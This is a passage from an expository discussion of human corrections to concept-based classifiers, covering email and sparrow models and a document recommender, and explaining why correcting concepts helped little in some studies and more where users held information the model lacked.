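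There may also be little to gain from correcting the concepts. The email model was 92.3% accurate on its full test set with its own concept values and about 93% with the true ones. Bogani and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit mainly to the subjective concepts and the familiar task, but the small average gain possible even with perfect corrections could explain much of it.

The sparrow model had more room to improve, from 81.4% to 100%, but that ceiling is somewhat artificial. All birds of a species share the same concept labels, so the true labels form only two patterns here, and any label predictor that can tell them apart will score 100%. A person describing what is visible on a particular bird may not reproduce either pattern.

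Simulations also measure the accuracy of the model's output, whereas these experiments measure the accuracy of a person who may ignore it. A person who sees a sparrow's striped chest and knows what the stripes mean can identify the bird without telling the model about them. If they don't know what the stripes mean, they may correct the concept, see the right label and still choose the wrong one.

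Corrections have worked better where the person has information that the model lacks. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study of a system that recommended documents based on a list of the user's interests. When people edited the list, the recommendations became 20–47% more accurate. Those users knew their own interests far better than most participants in the sparrow study knew sparrows.
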